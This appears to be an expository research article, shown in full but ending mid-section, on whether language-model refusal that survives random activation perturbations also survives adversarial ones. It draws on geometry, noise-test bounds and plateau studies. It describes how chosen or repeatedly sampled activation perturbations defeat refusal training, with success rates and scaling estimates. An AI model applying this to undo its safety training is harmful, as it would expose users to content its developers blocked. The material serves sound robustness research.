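# Random and adversarial perturbations of language model activations: what robustness to one says about robustness to the other

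## Activations, perturbations and the question of robustness

A large language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, transforms them through a series of layers, and converts the result into a prediction of the next piece of text. Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can change the activations partway through this computation. Such a change is called a perturbation. Its direction can be random, or someone can choose it to cause a failure, such as making the model answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse. Robustness is the degree to which a model's behaviour stays the same under perturbation. Small random perturbations seldom change whether a model refuses. How strongly this suggests robustness to chosen perturbations affects how much trust a model's safety training deserves.

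### From tokens to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that handles text as tokens (words or parts of words). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the computation in three steps. An embedding converts each token into a vector, an ordered list of d numbers. A stack of layers transforms the vectors, and an unembedding turns the final vector into a score for every token that could come next. The software uses those scores to pick a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

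Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "bank" can reflect the word "river" earlier in the sentence. A small network called a multilayer perceptron works on each token's vector separately. Each part computes a result from the vector and adds it back. The running sum is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) examined four models, each with seven or eight billion parameters. Their vectors have a dimension d of 3,584 or 4,096, and the models have 28 or 32 layers.

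Because the layers work by addition, an experimenter can add something too. The usual intervention replaces an activation x at one layer with

x′ = x + αv

where v is a vector of length 1 that fixes the direction and α is a number that fixes the distance. The remaining layers then run as normal on the altered activation. According to Elhage and colleagues, information added to the residual stream persists unless a later layer actively deletes it, so a perturbation made halfway up the stack can influence every layer above. When the direction stands for a concept, such as a language or a writing style, practitioners call the technique activation steering.

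A perturbation can also remove part of an activation x. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) gives the standard formula, x′ = x − (x·r)r, which deletes the component of x along a unit vector r. The edit's length is |x·r|, which depends on the activation rather than on a strength the experimenter sets.

### Refusal and its measurement

Developers train models to decline requests for help with fraud, weapons and similar harms. To test whether a perturbation undoes this training, researchers send the perturbed model a set of harmful requests and have a judge, usually a second language model, classify whether each reply answers the request. The harmful compliance rate is the share of requests classified as answered. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 100 requests in ten categories of harm, and the models it tested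 answered none of them without a perturbation.

Scoring is difficult because a perturbation can damage a model's language as well as its refusals. A badly disturbed model may repeat one phrase or produce gibberish, which is neither a refusal nor help. A simple scoring method searches the start of the reply for stock refusal phrases such as "I cannot". The version described in *INSEP* (2026), a paper on defending refusal against tampering, looks for 23 such phrases in the first 150 characters. Gibberish contains none of them, so a researcher who counts every non-refusal as compliance will overstate the harm. The same method can also understate it. Korznikov and colleagues saw replies that opened with a disclaimer and then gave the harmful content in full.

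Counting gibberish as safe removes the first error but can make a model seem to resist large perturbations better than moderate ones. Korznikov and colleagues used this rule, and in Falcon3-7B, harmful compliance peaked at 3% and then fell as the perturbations grew, because the larger ones produced nonsense. Reporting the share of incoherent replies separately avoids this confusion. *INSEP* uses one judge to decide whether a reply refuses, whether it is coherent and whether it directly attempts the request, and a different classifier to assess harm. *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) counts a success only when the text has not degenerated, and also reports the share of requests lost to degeneration.

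Judges also make mistakes, though the known error rates are modest. When Korznikov and colleagues checked 100 replies that their judge had flagged as harmful, they disagreed with six. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), human raters found 4 of 67 flagged replies incoherent. These checks can reveal false alarms but not how many harmful replies a judge missed, which matters when a study reports a rate of harmful replies close to zero.

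### Why size is relative

The length of a perturbation means little unless we also know the length of the activation it changes. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports that activations grow exponentially longer with depth in every model tested, at rates that differ even within one model family. A vector of length 10 is half as long as an activation of length 20 but only a twentieth as long as one of length 200. Most transformers also rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer, so a perturbation's effect on the layer's input depends on the ratio of the two lengths. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) notes that one fixed strength would be negligible at one place in a model and overwhelming at another. Researchers still conventionally report strengths in raw units, as *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) observes.

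Relative size solves the problem by division:

s = (length of the perturbation) / (typical length of an activation at that layer)

Raj defines the typical length as the average length of unperturbed activations, so a perturbation of relative size 1 is as long as an average activation. A random direction in thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to a given activation, so a random perturbation of that size turns an activation of average length by about 45 degrees and lengthens it by about 41%. At a relative size of 0.5, the angle is about 27 degrees. These are large changes by everyday standards, and many published experiments use perturbations in this range.

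The average length is a fair reference only if activations at a layer have similar lengths. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) checked this in eight models on the final tokens of 5,918 question-and-answer pairs. Beyond the first three layers, the standard deviation of the lengths was at most 14.6% of their mean. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found much larger variation across most layers of Google's Gemma models. In such a model, a perturbation of constant length is larger relative to some tokens' activations than to others'. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* avoids this by scaling the perturbation to each token's own activation.

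### From one random draw to full search

A random perturbation has a direction drawn without regard to the model's behaviour. An optimised, or adversarial, perturbation has a direction chosen to cause a particular failure, by search or by analysis of the model. The two are ends of a scale that measures how much the person choosing the direction first learns from the model.

A single draw is at the random end, and averaging over many draws estimates how often an arbitrary perturbation causes failure. Korznikov and colleagues added each of 1,000 random vectors while a model answered each of their 100 requests. Average harmful compliance was 4.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, with vectors of relative size 0.75, and 3.8% for Qwen2.5 7B, with vectors of relative size 0.5.

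An attacker who can draw repeatedly and keep whatever works is much more likely to succeed than one who draws once. If each draw succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n draws succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 4.6%, fifty draws succeed about 90% of the time. That 4.6% is an average, and compliance varied widely between requests. On Llama, it was 13% in the fraud category and 0.1% in the sexual content category, and at those rates fifty draws would succeed with probability 99.9% and 5% respectively. Korznikov and colleagues also selected vectors this way. For a single request, at a strength tuned to that request, they typically needed 100 to 500 draws to collect 20 that worked. They drew the vectors at random but used the model's replies to choose which to keep, so the kept vectors were not a random sample.

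In a subspace search, the attacker confines the perturbation to a limited set of directions and looks for the best combination of them. The directions may be arbitrary or come from analysis of the model. The refusal direction, for example, is the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, found that the number of next tokens an attacker could dictate exactly rose in proportion to the fraction of activation dimensions the attacker controlled.

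Full search uses every dimension and usually relies on gradients. A gradient is a list of d numbers, one for each number in the activation, that measure how quickly a score, such as the probability of a chosen reply, changes as that number increases. A search program computes the gradient, moves the perturbation a small step in the direction that improves the score, and repeats. This requires white-box access to the model's weights and activations.

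Fort found that perturbing the activations of a single token could control up to about 100 of the tokens that followed. Changing the input text was far less effective. In a model with 70 million parameters, controlling one output token required substituting about eight input tokens, but perturbing only about one twenty-fourth of a single token's activations. Fort attributes most of the difference to the number of dimensions each method controls. These results concern control of exact text, not refusal, and the scaling law is based on the number of dimensions perturbed, not on how far the activations are moved.

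The relevant distance for robustness is the worst-case distance, the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the behaviour in question. Every method on the scale can only give an upper bound on it. For example, if a perturbation of relative size 0.3 defeats refusal, the worst-case distance is at most 0.3 in those units. A failed search at that size shows very little, because a better search might have succeeded.

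### Why two random tests can disagree

Two studies that both report adding random noise may have done quite different things. They can differ most obviously in the relative size of the noise, but also in the layer where they add it. Korznikov and colleagues saw harmful compliance drop sharply when they moved the perturbation from the middle of the model to late layers.

The choice of which tokens to perturb also matters. Korznikov and colleagues perturbed every token of the request and the answer except special formatting tokens. Bodin and colleagues started at the last token of the request, and Fort perturbed only the first few tokens of the input. If an experimenter applies the same relative perturbation at n tokens whose activations have similar lengths, the combined perturbation is √n times as long as a perturbation at one token. A worst-case distance is therefore ambiguous unless the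 experimenter specifies which tokens it includes.

An experimenter who perturbs many tokens must also decide whether to add the same vector to all of them or draw a new one for each. If a later attention step averages evenly over 100 tokens, a fixed vector keeps its full length, while 100 independent vectors mostly cancel, leaving an average about a tenth as long. Independent noise should therefore be a milder test than a fixed vector of the same size per token, at least where the model averages over tokens this way.

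The last choice is the distribution of directions. An isotropic draw makes every direction equally likely, but real activations vary much more along some directions than others. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) compared isotropic directions with ones built from random vectors that share the mean and covariance of real activations. At equal length, the matched directions changed the model's next-token probabilities more. GPT-2 is a small model from 2019 and the experiment did not test refusal, but the result is a reason not to treat isotropic noise as the only kind of random perturbation.

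This also complicates the most common use of random vectors, as a control. Raj, for example, adds random vectors of the same length as an extracted vector to check that the extracted vector's effect comes from its direction. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) argues that matching length is not enough, since an isotropic vector does less damage downstream, and strengthens the random vector until both disturb the output equally. Matching the disturbance is sensible for testing claims about what a direction means, but for claims about robustness at a given perturbation size, equal length is the right comparison, and the random vector's weaker effect is part of what needs explaining.

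### The inference from random to worst-case robustness

The reasoning under examination has one premise and one conclusion:

- Premise: random perturbations of relative size s rarely change whether the model refuses.
- Conclusion: the model's refusal is robust to perturbations of relative size s.

The premise is that, on average over some distribution of directions and some set of requests, only a small share of perturbations of size s cause failure. To reassure anyone worried about an attacker, the conclusion has to be that no perturbation of that size causes failure, or equivalently that the worst-case distance is greater than s. The premise doesn't establish this, because a small share can still be greater than zero. Even if 1,000 independent draws on one request produced no failures, they would show, at 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 0.3% of draws from that distribution cause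 failure on that request.

"Robust" can also mean, more weakly, that accidental disturbances will seldom matter. Tests with random perturbations can establish this, provided the accidents resemble the perturbations sampled. It is a mistake to establish this weaker claim and then rely on the stronger one, which also covers adversarial perturbations.

The argument supports the strong claim only if we also assume that whenever any perturbation of size s defeats refusal, a substantial share of perturbations of that size do too. Whether this is true depends on the shape of the region of activations where refusal fails. If the region surrounds the normal activation on many sides, random tests would detect it almost as soon as the perturbations were large enough to reach it. If it is close in only one direction, random tests might miss it, because a random vector in d dimensions typically has only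 about 1/√d of its length along any one direction chosen in advance, or 1/64 when d is 4,096.

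## The geometry of random and worst-case directions

By symmetry, a random vector in d dimensions has only about 1/√d of its length along any one direction. This determines how much longer random noise must be than a chosen perturbation to cause the same failure.

### How much of a random vector points one way

The squared components of a vector v of length 1 in d dimensions add up to 1. If v is random, with every direction equally likely, each squared component has the same average, 1/d, so a typical component has a size of about 1/√d. The same is true of the component of v along any direction fixed in advance, because we can rotate the axes until one of them lies along that direction.

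When the dimension d is large, the component of a random unit vector along a chosen direction closely follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. In 4,096 dimensions, about 95% of random unit vectors therefore have a component between −0.031 and 0.031, and fewer than one in a billion has a component beyond ±0.1. Three dimensions are a poor guide to this because the component there is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, so one random unit vector in ten has a component above 0.8.

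### Crossing a flat boundary

Suppose a model refuses at activation x, and a flat boundary separates the activations at which it refuses from those at which it answers. Let h be the distance from x to the boundary, and let w be the unit vector that points straight at it. An attacker who knows w needs a perturbation of length h, so h is the worst-case distance. A perturbation αv in a random direction v advances only α(v·w) towards the boundary, and it crosses when

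α(v·w) ≥ h

Since v·w is typically about 1/√d in size, the length α must be about √d × h. In 4,096 dimensions, a random perturbation must typically be about 64 times as long as the worst-case one.

The multiple depends on the failure rate we choose. Half of all random directions point away from the boundary and never cross it, however long the perturbation. At a length of √d × h, about 16% of random perturbations cross. In a normal distribution, 1% of values lie more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so 1% of perturbations cross at a length of √d × h / 2.33. In 4,096 dimensions, that length is about 28 times the worst-case distance.

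Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved the √d relationship for linear classifiers, which sort inputs by which side of a flat boundary they fall on. They also trained one to tell handwritten 4s from 5s, with every image scaled to length 1. The average worst-case distance was 0.08, while random noise had to reach a length of 0.97, nearly that of the image itself, before 1% of draws changed the answer. The ratio of these two lengths is about 12, which matches √d / 2.33 for images of 28 by 28 pixels. Two classifiers with curved boundaries had ratios of about 11 and 10.

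A classifier can also make no errors on unperturbed inputs and still have a decision boundary close to them. Fawzi and colleagues describe a task in which each image contains a vertical or a horizontal line, and the images with vertical lines are slightly brighter. A linear classifier can sort these images perfectly by brightness alone, but a faint, uniform change in brightness reverses its answer. For images of four pixels, they also give a quadratic classifier that sorts the images perfectly by detecting the direction of the line. Only a perturbation large enough to alter the line can change its answer.

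### Searching a small part of the space

If the search is restricted to a random subspace, the required length lies between these two extremes. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) analysed this case, which they call semi-random noise, in *Robustness of classifiers*. They draw a random m-dimensional subspace and look for the shortest perturbation within it that changes the classifier's answer. This is random noise when m = 1 and the full worst-case search when m = d.

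The same symmetry argument gives the answer. Each of the m dimensions contains on average 1/d of the squared length of w, so the subspace as a whole contains about √(m/d) of its length, and the search needs a perturbation √(d/m) times as long as the worst-case one. Their Theorem 1 makes this precise for flat boundaries. If hₘ is the length of the shortest successful perturbation in the subspace, then with high probability

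√ζ₁ × √(d/m) × h ≤ hₘ ≤ √ζ₂ × √(d/m) × h

where ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend on m and on the level of confidence but not on d. In the case the paper plots, both are between 0.8 and 1.3 once m reaches 250. For a single random direction the range is much wider, because a random line can run almost parallel to the boundary and travel a very long way before it crosses.

An attacker who can search a random 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only about ten times as long as the worst-case one. In 4,096 dimensions, 1% is 41 directions. For a decision with two outcomes, such as refusing or answering, the theorem gives a required length between about 8 and 14 times the worst-case distance, with at least 90% probability. If the attacker can search a quarter of the dimensions, the multiple falls to two. A model with a short worst-case distance is thus vulnerable to mostly random perturbations if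 the attacker can optimise the small remainder.

The subspace doesn't have to be strictly random for this to work. Fawzi and colleagues built one from shifted and resized copies of three words. It had about one dimension for every 228 in the image. A combination of the words too faint to see changed a network's label for the image.

### When the boundary curves

Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so the result needs a condition on curvature. Fawzi and colleagues define it by fitting balls against the boundary. At each point of the boundary, they take the largest ball that touches it there while staying entirely on one side. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the radius of the smallest such ball, taken over both sides and the whole boundary. Their second theorem and its corollary show that the √(d/m) relationship survives, with somewhat looser constants, if

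κh ≤ (0.2/ζ₂) × (m/d)

This is a demanding requirement. When ζ₂ is close to 1, the boundary's radius of curvature must be at least 5d/m times the worst-case distance. That is 500 times for a search over 1% of the dimensions, and more than 20,000 times for a single random direction in 4,096 dimensions.

Curvature matters because a random perturbation long enough to reach the boundary travels mostly sideways. In the semi-random case, it moves about √(d/m) × h sideways in order to advance by h. Over a sideways distance L, a boundary with radius of curvature R bends by about L²/2R, which here equals (d/m)h²/2R. This bend is small compared with h only if R is much larger than (d/m)h/2. Curvature too slight to notice near the activation can therefore determine whether noise ever reaches the failure region. The curvature condition is sufficient but not necessary for the rule to hold.

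Because κ is hard to measure in high dimensions, Fawzi and colleagues instead tested the prediction on four combinations of image network and dataset, with 1,000 images for each. When they searched a random 1% of the dimensions, the average perturbation they needed was 4% to 10% longer than predicted. They also plotted two-dimensional slices through the worst-case direction and a random one, and found that the boundaries were nearly flat except where the regions of several labels met.

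A decision boundary that is flat along random directions can still curve along the directions an attacker would use. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured boundary curvature in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The boundaries curved notably more within subspaces built from adversarial directions than within random subspaces. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs perturbed to fool it, made the boundaries flatter, most of all in the adversarial subspaces.

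### Noise that favours some directions

The factor of √d assumes isotropic noise. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extended the result to Gaussian noise that varies more along some directions than others. If we scale the noise so that its mean squared length is 1, the ratio of random to worst-case length is roughly

1 / (standard deviation of the noise along w)

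For isotropic noise the standard deviation is 1/√d, so the ratio is again √d. If the noise has 100 times the average variance along w, the ratio in 4,096 dimensions falls from 64 to 6.4. The proof requires only that the part of the boundary that the noise can reach lies between two parallel planes on either side of the boundary's nearest point. To test the result, Franceschi and colleagues added noise only to the brightest pixels of 30,000 photographs. The ratio for a large image network was mostly between half and twice √d, though it was higher for some images with many white pixels.

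Language model activations are similarly uneven, and *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) describes an extreme case. Random changes to prompts that preserved their meaning substantially affected performance, which is unexpected under the high-dimensional theory. The paper attributes this to the features relevant to each task varying along only four or five principal components, the directions of greatest variation. In five dimensions, √d is only about 2.2. This finding doesn't change the calculation for isotropic noise that an experimenter injects, which still spreads over all 4,096 dimensions. But it makes 64 a poor estimate of the safety margin against natural disturbances such as rewording, which may push activations along the few directions relevant to the task.

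### Turning a failure rate into a distance

For a flat boundary, the failure rate under noise determines the worst-case distance exactly. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, state the relationship for Gaussian noise, in which every component of the perturbation is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The total length of such noise is close to σ√d. Only the component that points at the boundary matters, and the perturbation causes a failure when that component exceeds h. If μ is the share of perturbations that fail, then

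h = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t, and its inverse Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. The minus sign in the formula makes the distance positive whenever fewer than half of the perturbations fail. The formula is named after the half-space, which is the set of points on one side of a flat boundary.

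The dimension matters only when we compare h, the distance to the boundary, with the length of the noise. Ford and colleagues consider a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 dimensions, and noise with σ = 0.1, which has a typical length of 5.54. If 1% of these perturbations cause an error and the boundary is flat, the boundary is 0.23 from the image, 24 times closer than a typical noisy image. In three dimensions, noise with the same σ would have a typical length of about 0.17, so a boundary at 0.23 would be farther away than most of the noisy images.

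In 2019 they compared this prediction with several image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies caused an error, then used a gradient search to look for the nearest error. Most results were close to the half-space prediction. An adversarially trained network differed from it the most, with the nearest errors found farther away than predicted. The search can miss closer errors, so the measured distances are upper bounds.

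The prediction can be far off for a single input, as one of their examples shows. When they added noise to a photograph of a panda, 0.1% of the noisy copies were labeled "miniature poodle". The formula predicted a distance of 0.246 to the boundary with that label, and a search aimed at the same label found an error at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found one at 0.024, about a tenth of the formula's prediction. A good fit on most images is therefore weak evidence about the worst-case distance for any one image, and an attacker can choose which input to attack.

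### A worked example for activations

The same formula applies to activations. If d is 4,096 and the noise is about as long as the activation, σ is 1/64 of the activation's length. If 1% of random perturbations stop the model from refusing and the boundary is flat, the boundary is 2.33σ away, or about 3.6% of the activation's length.

After n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The table below converts these limits into distances, assuming the boundary is flat.

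| Result with noise of relative size 1 | Failure rate | Distance to a flat boundary, as a share of the activation's length |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of draws fail | 1% | 3.6% |
| No failures in 1,000 draws | below 0.3% | more than 4.3% |
| No failures in 1 million draws | below 0.0003% | more than 7% |
| No failures in 40 billion draws | below 0.0000000075% | more than 10% |

A 1% failure rate puts the estimated boundary at 3.6%, and a thousand tests without a failure move it only to beyond 4.3%. A million tests without a failure move it to 7%. The estimate grows slowly because the tail of the normal distribution falls steeply, so a slightly more distant boundary means a much lower failure rate. Ford and colleagues give a similar figure for ImageNet. Even with very heavy noise (σ = 0.6), the error rate would have to be below one in 10¹⁵ for the half-space formula to put the nearest error beyond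 a distance of 5. Changes shorter than that are almost imperceptible in those images.

Large differences in failure rates can therefore correspond to small differences in distance to the boundary. On Llama 3.1 8B, for example, Korznikov and colleagues measured compliance rates of 13% for fraud and 0.1% for sexual content with perturbations of relative size 0.75. If the boundaries were flat, these rates would put them at about 1.3% and 3.6% of the activation's length at each perturbed token, so a 130-fold difference in compliance would correspond to less than a threefold difference in distance. These distances are only illustrative, because each rate averages over several requests whose boundaries may be at quite different distances.

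### What failures under noise imply

If noise of a given length causes a failure, the worst-case distance is at most that length. The half-space formula gives a much shorter distance, but it assumes the boundary is flat. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality doesn't depend on the boundary's shape, but it bounds the distance to failure from a typical noisy activation rather than from the original one.

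The inequality bounds the distance to the nearest failure from a noisy activation, meaning the activation after a random perturbation is added. If a share μ of Gaussian perturbations cause failure, and μ is less than one half, the median of this distance is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). This is the same expression as in the half-space formula, but the bound holds for a failure region of any shape. A half-space is the best case for the defender because it keeps the noisy activations as far from failure as the failure rate allows.

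In the worked example, a 1% failure rate therefore guarantees that at least half of all noisy activations have a failure within 3.6% of the original activation's length, but the original itself can be much farther from one. Suppose the model fails at every activation more than 1.026 lengths from the original and at none closer. The length of Gaussian noise in 4,096 dimensions varies by only about 1%, so noise that is typically as long as the activation would land in this region about 1% of the time. A typical noisy activation would be about 0.026 lengths from failure, which satisfies the inequality, but the original would be 1.026 lengths away, 28 times as far as the half-space formula would suggest.

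Ford and colleagues conclude that errors on noisy images are enough to show that a model is insecure. The inequality supports this without further assumptions when an attacker starts from a noisy input, but when the attacker starts from a clean input, the conclusion depends on the observation that real networks behaved much like half-spaces.

Noise tests can still help expose weak defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences for image classifiers that other researchers had already shown to be ineffective against adversarial attacks, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. But a network that resists small adversarial changes can also do badly on a noise test. An adversarially trained network for handwritten digits resisted small changes to every pixel, but was only 78.2% accurate under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Earlier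 work had found that this network learned to round pixels towards black or white. Rounding absorbs small changes but fails under larger ones, so the network's boundary was far from flat.

Isoperimetric arguments also apply to errors on ordinary inputs. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) surveys results showing that if inputs are suitably concentrated, any classifier that makes some errors on ordinary inputs has an error close to nearly every input. Dohmatob also proves limits that depend only on the geometry of the task and hold even for classifiers that make no ordinary errors. These theorems assume properties of the input distribution that nobody has established for language model activations.

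### What an absence of failures leaves open

If noise causes no failures, the half-space formula gives a lower bound on the worst-case distance, as in the last three rows of the table. This bound has no version that holds for every shape, unlike the bound on noisy points.

The simplest counterexample is a model that fails only inside a narrow tube, which begins 1% of the activation's length away from the activation and runs straight outwards. An attacker who knows the tube's direction can reach it with a perturbation of that size. A random perturbation lands in the tube only if nearly all of its 4,095 components perpendicular to the tube are close to zero, which in practice never happens.

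Random tests can miss a wide region too. If the tube is replaced by a cone that contains every perturbation within 60 degrees of the dangerous direction, again starting at a relative size of 0.01, an attacker could get the direction wrong by 59 degrees and still succeed. In three dimensions, such a cone would contain a quarter of all directions, and a handful of random tests would find it. In 4,096 dimensions, the probability that a random vector falls within 60 degrees of a given direction is less than one in 10²⁵⁰.

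Fawzi and colleagues found a milder version of this in trained classifiers in 2015. Support vector machines with a radial kernel often assigned one label only to small pockets of the space and the other label to everything else. For an input outside the pockets, random noise may land in a pocket less than 1% of the time, however large the noise is. By that 1% measure, the input's robustness to noise is then infinite. The average worst-case distances for two such classifiers were 0.16 and 0.32, for images of length 1. A more general analysis, *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023), similarly concludes that even a small margin between the data and the boundary can prevent random sampling from detecting a vulnerability.

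Noise can also miss a failure region that is closer than the points it samples. Nearly all Gaussian perturbations in high dimensions have almost the same length, so a test at relative size 1 samples points at about that distance and almost none closer. If a failure region began at 0.01 and ended at 0.5, the test would almost never sample it. Repeating the test at several lengths fixes this but doesn't help find failures confined to a narrow cone of directions.

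How much these counterexamples matter depends on the shapes that real networks produce. Paiton and colleagues have the most direct evidence, again from image networks. For each of 100 test images, they searched for the nearest error, then for the nearest error in a perpendicular direction, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, and the boundary usually stayed close in random combinations of these directions too. They conclude that errors fill large, continuous regions, rather than isolated points or sharp spikes as earlier work had suggested.

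These results make a needle-like tube unlikely in such networks but are compatible with a cone. Fifty directions are less than 2% of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, and a random perturbation has about 99% of its length in the remaining dimensions. A failure region can therefore be wide in every direction that an attacker would try first and still be too narrow for noise to land in. Near ordinary images, the boundaries of normally trained networks also curved away from the image on average. Noise crosses such a boundary less often than a flat one at the same distance, so the half-space formula would overestimate the worst-case distance.

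Noise might also have little effect on a language model because of activation plateaus, which are regions around normal activations where small changes barely alter the output. To put a lower bound on the worst-case distance, we need to either know the boundary's shape or use a decision rule that includes the noise, as in methods that average a classifier's answers over many noisy copies of an input.

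## Why language models absorb small random perturbations

For a given boundary between two behaviours, the √d ratio reflects how much of a random vector points towards it. Random perturbations also have little effect because the layers of a trained model damp them. An activation near the start of a model can turn by tens of degrees and leave the output almost unchanged. Whether damping also weakens chosen perturbations depends on whether it covers every direction or only those the model uses little.

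### Plateaus around normal activations

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, reported the effect in the smallest version of GPT-2. They fed the model ten-token pieces of web text, rotated the last token's activation towards a random direction at an early layer, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They mainly used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they separate. When they started from real activations, the divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, which displaces an activation by 0.68 of its length. When they started from artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution, the output began to change at once. Activation plateaus therefore occur around the activations that real text produces, and are not a general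 property of the network's arithmetic.

Part of the flatness may come from measuring the effect with KL divergence. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found that KL divergence starts flat and then rises steeply even for perturbations just before the unembedding, where no layers remain to damp them. They therefore measured the distance between final-layer activations instead. The curve was still flatter around real activations than around artificial ones, but its early part sloped gently, so a plateau reduces the effect of a small perturbation without removing it.

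Another way to find plateaus is to move from one real activation to another. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) did this in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They took the activations A and B of two prompts after the first layer, replaced A with A + t(B − A) for 50 values of t between 0 and 1, and recorded how far the final-layer activation moved. When the prompts called for different continuations, the final-layer activation stayed close to its value for A, jumped at some intermediate t, and then stayed close to its value for B. When the prompts had nearly the same meaning, it changed at a steady rate, which suggests that A and B lay in the same stable region.

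These regions develop during training. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the output of untrained models changed at a nearly constant rate as the activation moved from one prompt's value to the other's. The jump between regions grew steeper with more training and with model size, up to seven billion parameters. Janiak and colleagues named Google's Gemma as an exception, although later work measured plateaus in Gemma 2. A steeper jump makes the flat parts flatter, but it does not move the edge farther away. A larger model could therefore look more stable under small noise and still change its output abruptly when the noise grows slightly.

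Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, traced where the flattening happens in GPT-2 Large. Each successive layer flattened the plateaus further and sharpened their edges, so a perturbation has less effect the more layers it passes through. The plateaus disappeared when they held the output of every multilayer perceptron fixed during the move from A to B, but doing the same to attention made little difference. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, report that adjacent layers in five of seven major open models systematically counteract each other's contributions to the residual stream, which might also shrink perturbations.

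Some evidence also suggests that later layers draw unusual activations back towards normal ones. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues inserted artificial activations into three models and tracked how much each layer lengthened or shortened them (*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, 2026). At first, the artificial activations often shrank where real ones grow, but over several layers their growth approached the normal rate. The layers also stretched the space between pairs of real activations, which keeps them apart, while artificial pairs generally shared one region.

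### Choosing a fair random vector

Heimersheim and Mendel also reported that perturbing a real activation towards another real one changed the output at a smaller perturbation size than perturbing it towards an artificial one with matching statistics. When Giglemiani and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,000 perturbations of each kind, the output changed fastest at an average relative size of about 0.37 towards real activations and 0.47 towards artificial ones. GPT-2 seemed more sensitive to directions that carried meaning.

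Lee and Heimersheim found a flaw in this design. A vector from activation x to a target equals the target minus x, so adding it partly erases x, and the erasure may account for much of the effect. They instead took the difference between two activations, neither of which was x. With these vectors, real activations and artificial ones with the same mean and covariance gave almost the same results. Heimersheim has since added a note to the 2024 post that he is less confident in the sensitivity result. The flaw does not affect the finding that real activations sit on plateaus, because that experiment varied the starting point, not the kind of direction.

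The same work shows why a random vector with the same covariance as the activations is a stricter control than an isotropic one. A vector extracted from activations lies mostly along the directions in which activations vary most. If it has more effect than an isotropic vector, the reason could be its meaning or just its alignment with those directions. Comparing it with a covariance-matched random vector rules out the second explanation.

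Lee and Heimersheim's tests of sparse autoencoders show how much the choice of noise matters. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks an activation into a small number of active components, each with its own direction. Earlier researchers had found that replacing an activation with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction changed the output far more than isotropic noise of the same length, and called the errors pathological. Most of the difference disappeared when the comparison used matched noise. Perturbations along the individual components' directions all changed the output more than isotropic noise did, but some changed it less than matched noise did.

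### Rotating an activation until the plateau breaks

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured the shape of the plateau's edge. They rotate an activation x through an angle α while keeping its length constant:

x(α) = cos α · x + sin α · ‖x‖ · u

Here ‖x‖ is the length of x, and u is the test direction with any component along x removed and the rest rescaled to length 1. Keeping the length of x constant separates the effect of changing its direction from the effect of changing its length. In small Pythia models, *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) found that changes of direction damaged next-token prediction up to 42.9 times as much as changes of length.

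Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotate the last token's activation by an angle α at an early layer and record how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moves, taking the median over 30 short pieces of web text. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest α at which this response exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the largest response that the less responsive direction can produce.

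They then rotate towards mixtures of two perpendicular directions, u₁ and u₂. A mixing angle φ sets the proportions, from all u₁ at 0 degrees to all u₂ at 90 degrees. If α₁ and α₂ are the plateau-breaking angles of the pure directions, the angles for the mixtures closely follow

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

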